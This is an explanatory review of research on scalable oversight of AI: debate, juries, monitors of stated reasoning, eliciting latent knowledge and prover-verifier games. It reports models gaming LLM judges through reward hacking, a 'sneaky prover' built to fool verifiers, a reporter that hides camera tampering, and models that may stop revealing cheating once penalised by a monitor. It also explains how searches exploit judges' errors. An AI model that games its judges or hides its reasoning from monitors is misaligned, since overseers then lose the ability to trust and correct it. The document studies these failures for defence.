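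They tested DeepSeek-14B on 398 multiple-choice questions, each with and without a sentence claiming that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. With the claim added, the model chose that option on 112 questions, including 48 that it had answered correctly without the claim. For example, it correctly linked a speech by Pope Urban II to pilgrimages, but switched to trade routes when told that a Stanford professor preferred that answer.

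The monitor, GPT-5.4, saw the question, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer for 22 cases. The model had switched in half of them, and the monitor classified all 22 correctly. But in every switched case the final answer was the wrong option the expert had supposedly endorsed, and in every other case it was the correct one. A rule that checked only whether the final answer was correct would also have scored 22 out of 22. The monitor's success is therefore no evidence that the reasoning was useful, let alone that it showed the real cause of the answer.

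In 73% of the selected cases, the reasoning mentioned the expert. This doesn't show how the expert's claim affected the answer, so Li and colleagues looked for its effect inside the model. They copied internal activity from a run without the claim into a run with it, and measured how far the model moved back towards the correct answer. Across seven such tests, they found no reliable sign that this worked better in switched cases than in the others. The reasoning may still have been faithful, since the claim's influence could be spread widely through the model or the tests could be too crude to find it.

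A monitor can also fail for reasons unrelated to the faithfulness of the reasoning. In a second experiment, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in computer programs. Suppressing an internal pattern associated with finding a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns, which is weak evidence that this part of the stated reasoning somewhat influenced the answer. Three AI judges, who had the reference answers, then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Their majority grade matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. In one case they accepted a claim about a memory overflow that couldn't have happened. Two human graders agreed only moderately, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, so an expert's verdict is an uncertain standard even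 for computer code.

An overseer doesn't always need the AI's reasoning to be faithful. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule against records of speakers and rooms. If the schedule must meet $J$ requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least $1/J$, whatever the AI says about how it made the schedule.

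### Reporting what the model knows or what a human would believe

Checks like these need records that the AI can't alter. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case without them. An AI guards a diamond in a building full of automatic equipment. It predicts what a camera will show under each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. To predict that video accurately, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the tampering will happen.

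Developers could try to extract this knowledge by training a second part of the AI, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on simple cases in which people can be confident of the truth. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this could produce. The direct translator puts what the AI has worked out into human terms. The human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so both fit correctly labeled training data equally well. If people sometimes mislabel a case, the human simulator fits the data better, because it copies their mistakes. The two reporters give different answers only when the tampering is too subtle for people to see, which is when the developers most need an honest answer.

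The human simulator is perfectly faithful if the target is the human's immediate verdict, but it fails if the target is the verdict of someone who knew about the tampering. Only the direct translator supplies the missing information.

Adding cameras makes tampering harder, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all of them. Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state, in the hope of favouring the direct translator. But the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could use the internal state merely as a source of randomness, to pick one of the situations that a human would consider consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary with the internal state but contain nothing a human couldn't have guessed.

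### Measuring each sense

How much researchers need to know in advance varies a great deal between these senses of faithfulness.

| Question | Test | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Does the method match people's immediate verdicts? | Ask them | Willing participants |
| Does it match expert verdicts? | Sandwiching | Experts who know more than the AI and agree with each other |
| Does it match a reflective verdict? | Compare it with the verdict of people who have all the information | Questions that such people can settle |
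| Does a debate convey something extra? | See how well its transcript predicts a hidden fact | A hidden fact that researchers chose beforehand |
| Can a monitor detect a behaviour? | Compare it with a simple baseline on new cases | Cases with trustworthy labels |
| Did the stated reasoning produce the answer? | Edit or shorten the reasoning and see whether the answer changes | Control over the model's reasoning, but no answer key |
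| Does a reporter say what the model knows? | Use cases that fool the people who label them | Truth that researchers know and the labellers do not |

Ought's experiments show how to create a stand-in for the reflective verdict. For example, a judge has to decide whether Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from wood pulp and ice, could have worked. The experts advising the judge have read an article about it, but the judge hasn't. The target is roughly what the judge would say after reading the article, and the researchers know the answer. Ought started with such questions because they have right and wrong answers. It intended to move on to questions about what people ought to do, for which the researchers would have no answer key.

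Christiano's equation suggests a test that needs no answer key. Researchers could give people a method's answers to related questions, let them think for a few days, and see whether they still agree with its verdict. If they change their minds, the method has not captured their considered judgement. Continued agreement is inconclusive, because the method may have captured that judgement or may have found an answer like V that everyone finds persuasive.

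Monitors have a similar limit. Li and colleagues note that once a monitor may be better than people, agreement with human labels can no longer show that it is right. For a security flaw, researchers can run the attack that the AI describes and see whether it works. They have no such check in the test for an honest reporter if the tampering is too subtle for them as well as the labellers. The direct translator and the human simulator would then disagree, and nobody could tell which one was right.

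## What does it mean for an oversight method to be robust?

A judge can get a question wrong even when people could find the right answer. A robust method has to withstand three threats that can lead to such errors.

In the company records example, a tired rater may make a random error that most raters would not, such as misreading the expiry date on a haulier's licence. Errors are systematic when raters share a weakness, such as trusting any memo written in confident legal language, so that most of them make the same mistake about the same memo. The third threat is an AI that finds out which mistakes raters make and writes its memos to cause them. It may do this on purpose or because training pushes it towards whatever memos raters approve.

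If judges make random errors, an oversight method needs a guarantee about averages. When each judge is right more often than not and the judges err independently, adding judges makes the majority verdict more reliable. If the errors are systematic, the method needs a guarantee for each question, because judges who do well on most questions may nearly all fail on a particular kind. If the AI looks for errors that judges make, the guarantee must hold in the worst case, across every answer and argument the AI could produce.

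### What more judges can fix

Suppose several judges vote independently and the majority decides. The table gives the chance that the majority is right.

| Chance that each judge is right | 1 judge | 3 judges | 11 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 92% | Over 99.99% |
| 40%, because the question misleads most people | 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, adding judges makes a majority verdict more accurate when each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and less accurate when each is more likely to be wrong.

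You can't tell which row applies from a judge's overall accuracy. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Each judge's average accuracy is still 70%, but a very large panel would get only three quarters of the questions right.

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for the effect of shared mistakes. If $K$ judges each err at a rate $\epsilon$, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is $\rho$, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

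$$\frac{1}{K}\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,[1+(K-1)\rho]$$

Using 100 judges cuts the variance to a hundredth of one judge's if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to about half if the correlation is 0.5, which two independent judges would also achieve. The best three-model panel in the study marked 89.61% of answers correctly, compared with 89.55% for the best single model, because the top models made mostly the same mistakes.

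### Errors that people share

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, looked for systematic errors in how people judge AI debates. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, by adding jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or by emphasizing information the judge had already seen. The side they rewrote was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

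Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single technique had a statistically clear effect alone. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models, so jargon or padding chosen at random would probably have less effect. However, a debater trained to win would presumably select its arguments similarly.

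Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side the researchers had rewritten. Judges also chose the rewritten side more often when it spoke first (67%) than when it spoke second (50%). Researchers can correct for a bias like this only if they have noticed it, in this case by tossing a coin for each judge to decide who speaks first. Each side then gets the advantage equally often, which turns the systematic error into a random one that voting can reduce.

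*Confirmation bias* examines a weakness that is harder to remove, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Its participants knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave a first answer alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. The model's first guess was right on three of the four questions.

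| Result of the first study | Without the two arguments | With the two arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy (model alone: 75%) | 69% | 73% |
| Typical increase in the odds people gave the model's guess | 5.0 times | 2.9 times |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. People who had read both arguments did noticeably better when the model was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Across both groups, the conversation typically multiplied the odds people gave the model's guess by 4.5 when the guess was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong.

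Each of the 192 participants had one conversation in which the model's guess was wrong, and 72 of them (38%) still ended with the right answer. That rate is close to the lower row of the voting table, so a larger panel would tend to do worse on such questions. Of the 72, 40 had caught the model contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together from several questions. For another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. A deceptive AI that gave consistent answers would be much harder to catch.

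The second study gave people more time and outside sources. It recruited 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and its reasons, and half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. The group with suggestions scored 73% and the other group scored 74%, while accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

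These results don't separate bias from reasonable trust. It makes sense to move towards the view of an adviser who is usually right, and only ten people did the research without seeing an AI answer. But the cause makes little difference to robustness, because if evaluators lean towards the AI's answer, their errors coincide with the AI's.

*Confirmation bias* also reanalyses the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. Another explanation is that harder questions led to longer conversations.

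### When something searches for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a share $q$ of an AI's wrong answers. If the AI can try $N$ unrelated wrong answers and find out which ones pass, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

With $q$ at 1%, this probability is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. A low error rate on ordinary answers is therefore little protection against an AI that chooses its answers. The AI could find answers that pass by experimenting on a copy of the judge, or training rewards could steer it towards them.

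People can search for a judge's errors too. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, cites studies with human participants in which malicious debaters could win by using ambiguous language. But the search doesn't require an intention to deceive. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs for four small tasks, in 12 batches of eight. Half of each program's score came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The two best programs served as examples for the next batch. A hidden set of tests, not used in the selection, measured whether each program worked.

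One task was to merge overlapping ranges of numbers. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 although they failed the hidden tests. The winning program merged ranges that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge had misunderstood the task in the same way, so it specifically praised the faulty line. Two of the other tasks showed no such effect because the programs were correct from the start.

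Gozel then had the judge write its own solution first and accept only programs that matched it. This eliminated the problem on the ranges task. On a task about reading time durations, the judge's own solution was wrong, and the number of high-scoring faulty programs rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the ranges task much better than Opus did, passing only 4 faulty programs out of 96, because it could solve the task itself. Four tasks are too few to show how common such failures are, but they show that keeping the best-scoring answers can be enough to find errors that a judge misses.

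### Judge hacking in training

Judge hacking means learning to win a judge's approval by exploiting its errors rather than by giving better answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems. The judge, another language model that stayed fixed during training, saw each problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the solution was right. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the eight.

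To detect hacking, Wang compared the judge's scores with correct answers that neither the judge nor the training used. For each pairing of model and judge, he first set a pass mark that 80% of correct solutions reached. He then tracked the share of wrong solutions that reached it, called the false positive rate (FPR). The judge's fooled fraction is

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

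where $\text{FPR}_0$ is the rate before training. It is 0 if the judge is no easier to fool than at the start, and 1 if every wrong solution passes. Wang dated the onset of hacking to the point where $h$ reached 0.5 and stayed there for two consecutive measurements. The table shows the results for judges from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Model in training | Judge | Correct answers, start to step 150 | Answers the judge accepted, start to step 150 | Typical onset |
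|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 33% to 9% | 68% to 100% | Step 19 |
| 0.5B | 3B | 33% to 25% | 57% to 91% | Step 26 |
| 0.5B | 7B | 33% to 33% | 47% to 58% | Step 192 (estimate) |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% to 43% | 78% to 99% | Step 21 |
| 1.5B | 3B | 61% to 59% | 69% to 90% | Step 37 |
| 1.5B | 7B | 61% to 61% | 66% to 78% | Step 90 |

The wrong solutions were usually fluent. One that the 7B judge accepted was correct until the last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 rather than 41. When Wang rewarded the models for correct answers instead, the larger one improved by about 5 percentage points. The smaller one showed no clear gain, so its failure to improve under a judge may have had causes other than the judge.

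How quickly hacking starts could depend on the gap in ability between the judge and the model in training, or on how good the judge is, whatever model it faces. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which also trains models with a critic, holds that hacking gets worse specifically when the judge is weaker than the model. Wang tested the two explanations with pairings chosen in advance. The 3B judge had about six times as many parameters as its 0.5B model, and the 7B judge had about five times as many as its 1.5B model. If the gap determined when hacking started, it should have started at least as late with the 3B judge as with the 7B judge. Instead, it started at step 26 with the 3B judge and step 90 with the 7B judge. A second comparison also favored the explanation based on the judge's own ability.

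Across all 12 pairings, which included judges from other families, judges that were better at telling right from wrong solutions beforehand ended up less deeply fooled (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). When the fooling began had no clear correlation with either the judge's ability or the gap, so what determines the timing remains an open question. Size alone was a poor guide to a judge's resistance. Three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

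The experiment provides little evidence about judges weaker than the AI they oversee, the main concern of scalable oversight. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it was about as good at the maths. Its smaller size did not appear to make it easier to hack.

### Security, completeness and soundness

Christiano's 2017 requirement that alignment techniques be secure, even under adversarial conditions, addresses this third threat. Tests alone can't establish security, since an adversary may choose a case that nobody tested, so argument and analysis are also needed. He did not expect AI to perform well in every such case, but he held that acceptable behaviour meant never responding to a bad input by actively trying to harm people, at least while people keep physical control of the hardware and the training process.

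The standard may be stricter than necessary. Researchers could spend years looking for a proof of security when an ordinary system would never have failed catastrophically in practice. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a less strict standard. Its argument for the safety of a debate-trained AI applies only where some errors are tolerable, as when no single mistake would do great harm.

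Completeness and soundness, two conditions from work on interactive proofs, express part of Christiano's standard mathematically. Completeness means that an honest AI can get a true claim accepted with probability at least $c$. Soundness means that no strategy can get a false claim accepted with probability above $s$, where $s < c$.

Soundness is a worst-case condition because it covers every strategy the AI could use. Once it holds, repetition becomes useful again. If a false claim has at most a one-third chance of passing each run, whatever the AI does, its chance of passing a majority of 101 runs is less than 1 in 1,000. Repetition helps because the one-third limit applies to each run, regardless of earlier results.

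A judge who rejects everything is perfectly sound but useless, so completeness is needed to rule that judge out. Christiano's separate requirement of competitiveness similarly rules out systems such as a spreadsheet, which is perfectly safe but can't do what a capable AI can. Soundness covers only the judge's verdicts, so an AI overseen by a sound judge could still fail Christiano's standard by doing harm in a situation that no judge reviewed.

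Completeness can also depend on the evidence being independent. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, discusses a debate protocol whose guarantee depends on a majority vote over separate pieces of evidence for each sub-claim. The protocol's designers acknowledge that it can't verify whether those pieces are independent. No specialist had checked the post's analysis.

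### The case for juries

A proof of soundness has to assume something about the judge, and systematic error can break that assumption. In a recursive debate, the debaters break a claim into smaller ones until the judge can decide. As described in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic judge errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that it is crucial for judges to be robust on every claim an adversary could steer the debate towards, not just on average.

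For example, suppose a judge handles most questions about waste law well but always misreads one kind of transport permit. A dishonest debater defending the company could make the whole case depend on such a permit, and the judge's good record on other questions would then be irrelevant.

Voudouris et al. propose juries of different judges, so that a false claim has to fool several of them at once. Suppose three judges each err on 10% of claims, and their errors are independent. A majority then errs on only 2.8%. If a debater can choose among ten unrelated claims, the chance that at least one fools a single judge is 65%, compared with 25% for the jury. With 100 claims, the chance of fooling the jury rises to 94%, so most of its protection is gone. If the three judges share all their errors, the jury is no better than a single judge, however many claims the debater can choose from.

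A jury therefore needs judges with different weaknesses, and those weaknesses are hard to identify in advance. Voudouris et al. leave open how to weight jurors by confidence, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether to mix people with AI models. Carro et al. tested several such juries, but their debaters argued for assigned claims and could not search for claims most likely to fool the jury.

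## Why do the three properties conflict?

A jury of three judges is harder to fool than a single judge, but it requires three times as much judging. Many changes to an oversight method similarly improve scalability, faithfulness or robustness but make one of the others worse. Some of these conflicts would remain under any design. Others come from particular designs, and researchers have found ways around a few of those.

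### More delegation means more places to fail

Amplification and recursive reward modelling keep the human's share of the work small by giving most of it to AI assistants. This helps with scalability, but every assistant is another place where something can go wrong. In the company records example, suppose the verdict rests on 100 separate judgements, such as whether the haulier's licence was valid on the day of each shipment, and a mistake in any of them would make the verdict wrong. If each judgement is 99% reliable and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is

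$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

So a verdict built from very reliable judgements would be wrong almost two times out of three. For a 90% chance of a correct verdict, each judgement would have to be about 99.9% reliable. Nested oversight has the same weakness, so the success rates that Engels and colleagues estimated fall further as the final AI gets stronger.

In amplification, errors can also grow from one round to the next, because distillation trains the new assistant on the previous round's answers, including the mistakes. Suppose a person consults ten assistants for each answer, and one bad reply is enough to make the answer wrong. If each assistant errs with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the combined answer is wrong with probability about $10\varepsilon$. An error rate of one in a million becomes one in a thousand after three rounds and about one in ten after five.

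Voting can stop this growth if the errors are random. With three independent assistants on each of the 100 judgements and a majority vote, the chance that all 100 are right rises from 37% to 97%. In the amplification example, the person could work out each answer three times, with ten fresh assistants each time, and take the majority. The new error rate is then roughly

$$3 \times (10\varepsilon)^2 = 300\,\varepsilon^2$$

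Voting lowers the error rate whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1 in 300. Starting from 1 in 1,000, the error rate falls to about 3 in 10,000 after one round and keeps falling. Starting from 1 in 100, it rises to 2.6% after one round and 13% after two. So voting works only if the assistants are already accurate enough, and it triples the computation.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) demonstrates this with real language models on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With the 20 disks used, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure. A separate model call proposed each move, and repeated calls voted on it. The system made no errors. Most moves needed very few votes, so the rare difficult ones added little to the total number of calls. However, some moves needed many more votes than the rest,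 as one would expect if the models tended to make the same mistake on them.

The puzzle is unusually well suited to voting because its rules fix how to split the task, each step has one right move, and identical votes are easy to count. Votes are harder to count when three assistants each describe how serious a breach of the waste law was, because someone first has to decide which answers agree. Voting also fails when a question misleads most judges. If just one of the 100 judgements is of this kind, the whole verdict will probably be wrong, however good the other 99 are.

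How the method combines its parts also matters. If a reviewer rejects a claim as soon as one check fails, adding checks makes false claims less likely to pass but true claims more likely to be rejected by accident. Zhang and colleagues calculate how many checks keep both kinds of error acceptably low. In one of their examples, a false claim has at most a 20% chance of passing each check that the reviewer carries out properly. The reviewer does so 98.5% of the time on the first check and slightly less often on each later one, because of fatigue. A review of 2 to 11 checks is then guaranteed to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. A single check doesn't give enough protection against false claims, and with 12 or more the guarantee for true claims no longer holds.

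These remedies all address accidental errors. An AI that looks for weaknesses in its overseers is a different problem, because copies of an overseer share the same weaknesses. In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano imagines an argument that would persuade him to sabotage the group he is working with. If ten copies of him read it, all ten would turn to sabotage. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) extended this worry to AI assistants. It argued that debate and recursive reward modelling would fail if the main AI could exploit the models that help supervise it, and that training would give it a strong incentive to do so. It rated the risk lower for an AI that only learns to imitate people, since such an AI gains little by fooling a helper.

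### Overseers who see only small pieces

One defence against a persuasive argument is to make sure no overseer reads it in full. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who reads as much of the material as they can in the time allowed, perhaps 15 minutes to a day, and can look at whatever their assistants send back. A low-bandwidth overseer deals only with very short questions from a limited set and passes larger documents to others without reading them. In the company records example, a high-bandwidth overseer might read a whole contract, while a low-bandwidth one might only decide whether one date comes before another.

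Christiano's essay explains why small pieces might be safer. He measures the complexity of a question $Q$ by how unlikely it would be to come up if someone generated questions at random in various sensible ways:

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

Here $\mu(Q)$ is the probability of generating $Q$. An attack is a message that makes an overseer stop cooperating. Attacks should be complex, because few people would hit on one by chance. If a group can split every question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack, none of its members will ever see an attack. An attack on the group would have to be more complex than one that works on a single person, and a group made of such groups would be even harder to attack.

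Safety then depends on whether the smallest pieces contain attacks, which people can test. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. Christiano guessed that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often, so a small team could do the equivalent of testing 100 million ($10^8$) random questions. That is the number of two-word phrases in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. He felt fairly safe assuming that $10^8$ questions would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of $10^{30}$, but was unsure where in between the danger would begin. Nobody had run the test, so these are his intuitions.

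Limiting how much each overseer sees makes the group less capable. Someone who learned French by living in France may translate a sentence well without being able to say how. If each overseer sees only a few words, nobody can use that skill, and the translation gets worse. If the task is split far enough, the group knows no French and can only recommend looking the words up in a dictionary. If an overseer can receive only a fixed set of questions, developers could write down all the answers in advance and replace the person with the list. Low-bandwidth oversight can therefore do only what a very large number of look-ups in such a list could do.

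Restricted overseers may still be able to do a great deal. For example, they can support the claim "this is a cat" with a claim about pointed ears, support that with a claim about two edges meeting at an angle, and continue down to single pixels, even though recognising a cat in a photograph seems to require looking at the whole picture. Christiano hoped that enough restricted overseers working together could become arbitrarily capable at reasoning, and could make up for lost skills by learning to use outside help, such as human translators. But outside help can expose them to attacks, so using it brings back the trade-off between ability and safety.

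Splitting a task into small pieces also doesn't guarantee that the whole is safe. Suppose one overseer answers "What does the user want?" and another answers "Which action would best achieve that?" Neither question is dangerous alone, but a system that combines them pursues its own estimate of the user's wishes, which may be wrong. Christiano thought that whoever splits the questions would need to understand this danger in advance and could not rely on good sense alone.

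The conflict between security and ability seems unavoidable for skills that people can use but not explain, as long as the overseer has to supply the skill. When people know how to split a task completely, as with the Hanoi puzzle, using small pieces need not reduce ability. Most of the work that developers want to oversee probably lies between these cases, and researchers don't yet know how much of it they could split.

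### Answers that a weak judge can check

A judge who can't follow an answer is unlikely to reach the verdict they would reach on reflection. Developers can train an AI to give only answers that its judge can follow, but the AI may then perform worse than one trained without that restriction. In that case, making verdicts more faithful would make the oversight method less scalable, because the lost performance gives developers a reason to do without oversight.

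Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, measured this loss of legibility with models from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct final answers, its accuracy rose but its written solutions deteriorated. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training the text was largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Human contractors, given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, made nearly twice as many mistakes on these solutions as on solutions from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

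The researchers addressed this with a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier learns from labelled examples to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then plays one of two roles. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, while the sneaky prover is rewarded for incorrect solutions that convince it. The sneaky solutions are added to the verifier's training examples for the next round, which makes the verifier less likely to fall for the same trick again.

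After several rounds of training, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's. But the prover's accuracy had risen only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained only for correctness.

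The game worked when the verifier's initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training in the game became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high, but solutions were again hard to follow and the verifier did not get better at resisting tricks. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work at all, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

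Kim and Lee argue that the tax arises because one model has to both find the answer and explain it to a weak verifier. They split these jobs between a solver and a translator. The solver first learns to get correct answers, with no restriction on how it writes. The translator then learns to turn the solver's work into something the verifier can check, without changing the answer.

| Model | Correct answers |
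|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model in a game like Kirchner and colleagues' | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappears, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The solver was Llama 2, a small model from 2023. The single model in the last row had to write its proof without reasoning first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The training needed an answer key, which an overseer who needs help judging the answers doesn't have. Without the key, the translator would have learned to make the solver's wrong answers convincing, and the solver was wrong 43% of the time.

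The translator also affects the faithfulness of the reasoning, because its proof may be unrelated to how the solver found the answer. This hardly matters for a maths problem, but it matters if the overseer reads the reasoning to find out what the AI was trying to do.

Splitting a question into parts makes a model's reasoning more faithful but its answers less accurate. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of answering 1,200 multiple-choice questions with an early Claude model. The model either reasoned step by step as usual, wrote sub-questions and answered them in the same text, or answered each sub-question in a separate conversation without seeing the original question.

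| | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Sub-questions in one text | Sub-questions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that change when researchers put a mistake into the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt hints at a wrong answer (percentage points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

If a mistake in the reasoning changes the answer, the model was probably using the reasoning. Most of the improvement on this test came simply from writing sub-questions, which reduced accuracy almost not at all. Only answering the sub-questions in separate conversations made the model resist misleading hints, and this lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. Both effects occur because the separate conversations leave out the original question, including the misleading hint and any useful context. Accuracy was still higher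 than the 79.7% the model scored when it was given worked examples but did no reasoning.

The loss of accuracy persists in newer models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers had a Gemini model set out its maths solutions in short numbered steps, hoping this would make the judge harder to exploit. The model's accuracy peaked lower than without the format and then fell quickly. The researchers speculate that keeping to the format left less capacity for the maths.

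Part of the tax seems avoidable, since a model can solve a problem in its own way and write the explanation afterwards. The rest depends on whether a short explanation exists. Suppose an AI that has seen thousands of licences recognises a forgery by faint patterns it can't reduce to a few points. Even if it is right, a judge who accepts only checkable claims would have to reject its answer. Rewarding the AI for checkable answers would then teach it to stop using this ability, however good the training method.

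### Keeping out manipulation and evidence together

An AI can mislead a judge through any channel it can use to inform one. Developers can make a judge harder to manipulate by restricting what the AI may say or what the judge may see, but these restrictions also keep out evidence the judge would need for a faithful verdict.

Ought (2020) ran an experiment with both kinds of restriction. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with sub-claims and short quotations from the review, and a second expert chose quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, either a sub-claim with its quotations or the main claim with its sub-claims, so no judge could be swayed by the argument as a whole. The method accepted a claim only if every step seemed sound according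 to the combined ratings of several people.

With settings chosen to keep false claims out, it accepted 11 of the 49 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. The researchers chose these settings after seeing the results, and under two other settings only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

Many of the mistakes came from what the judges could not see. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which made the claim seem likely. The full review made it clear that they were adults, since one was a college graduate, but no short quotation did. In another case, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad about the political message of a film banned in China. The sub-claims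 showed only that the reviewer was glad the film was reaching audiences elsewhere. The second expert could not point out the gap, because the rules allowed only quotations and the review contained no sentence about what the argument had left out.

Ought suggested letting the second expert explain objections in their own words. This would have helped in the China case, but it would also give a dishonest expert more room to persuade. Developers face the same tradeoff when they train AI critics, because a word limit that stops a critic from overwhelming the judge also stops it from explaining a subtle error.

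This conflict is partly inherent. A filter that removed only misleading material would have to identify it reliably, and developers who could build such a filter would hardly need the judge. Simpler filters, such as a limit on length, remove good and bad material alike. How much the judge loses depends on the task. Seeing only one page does little harm if the company's guilt depends on the expiry date of a licence on that page, but a judge who sees one page at a time may never notice a pattern across a year of correspondence.

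Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting what counts as evidence instead of what the judge may hear. In their conference example, the organiser can investigate anything suspicious in the schedule, including suggestions from the AI, but must also check requirements picked at random from the full list, with a probability fixed in advance. The guarantee depends only on the random checks, so the AI can't weaken it by steering the conversation.

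This freedom makes the review longer. Suppose the list has 20 requirements, the schedule violates one of them, and the organiser makes no mistakes. If every check is random, 59 checks bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5%. If only half are random on average, the same guarantee takes 119 checks, assuming the follow-up questions find nothing. In practice, they might well find the conflict sooner. The organiser thus keeps access to the evidence and a guarantee against manipulation, but the longer review reduces scalability.

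Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can also make the monitor less informative. Suppose a model cheats on 20 tasks out of 100, and the monitor catches 15 of the cases. Developers then penalise the model whenever the monitor finds signs of cheating. The model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. If the monitor finds nothing after training, the model may have become honest, or it may still cheat on 20 tasks without revealing it in its reasoning. The developers can't tell which, so they know less about its behaviour than they did before training.

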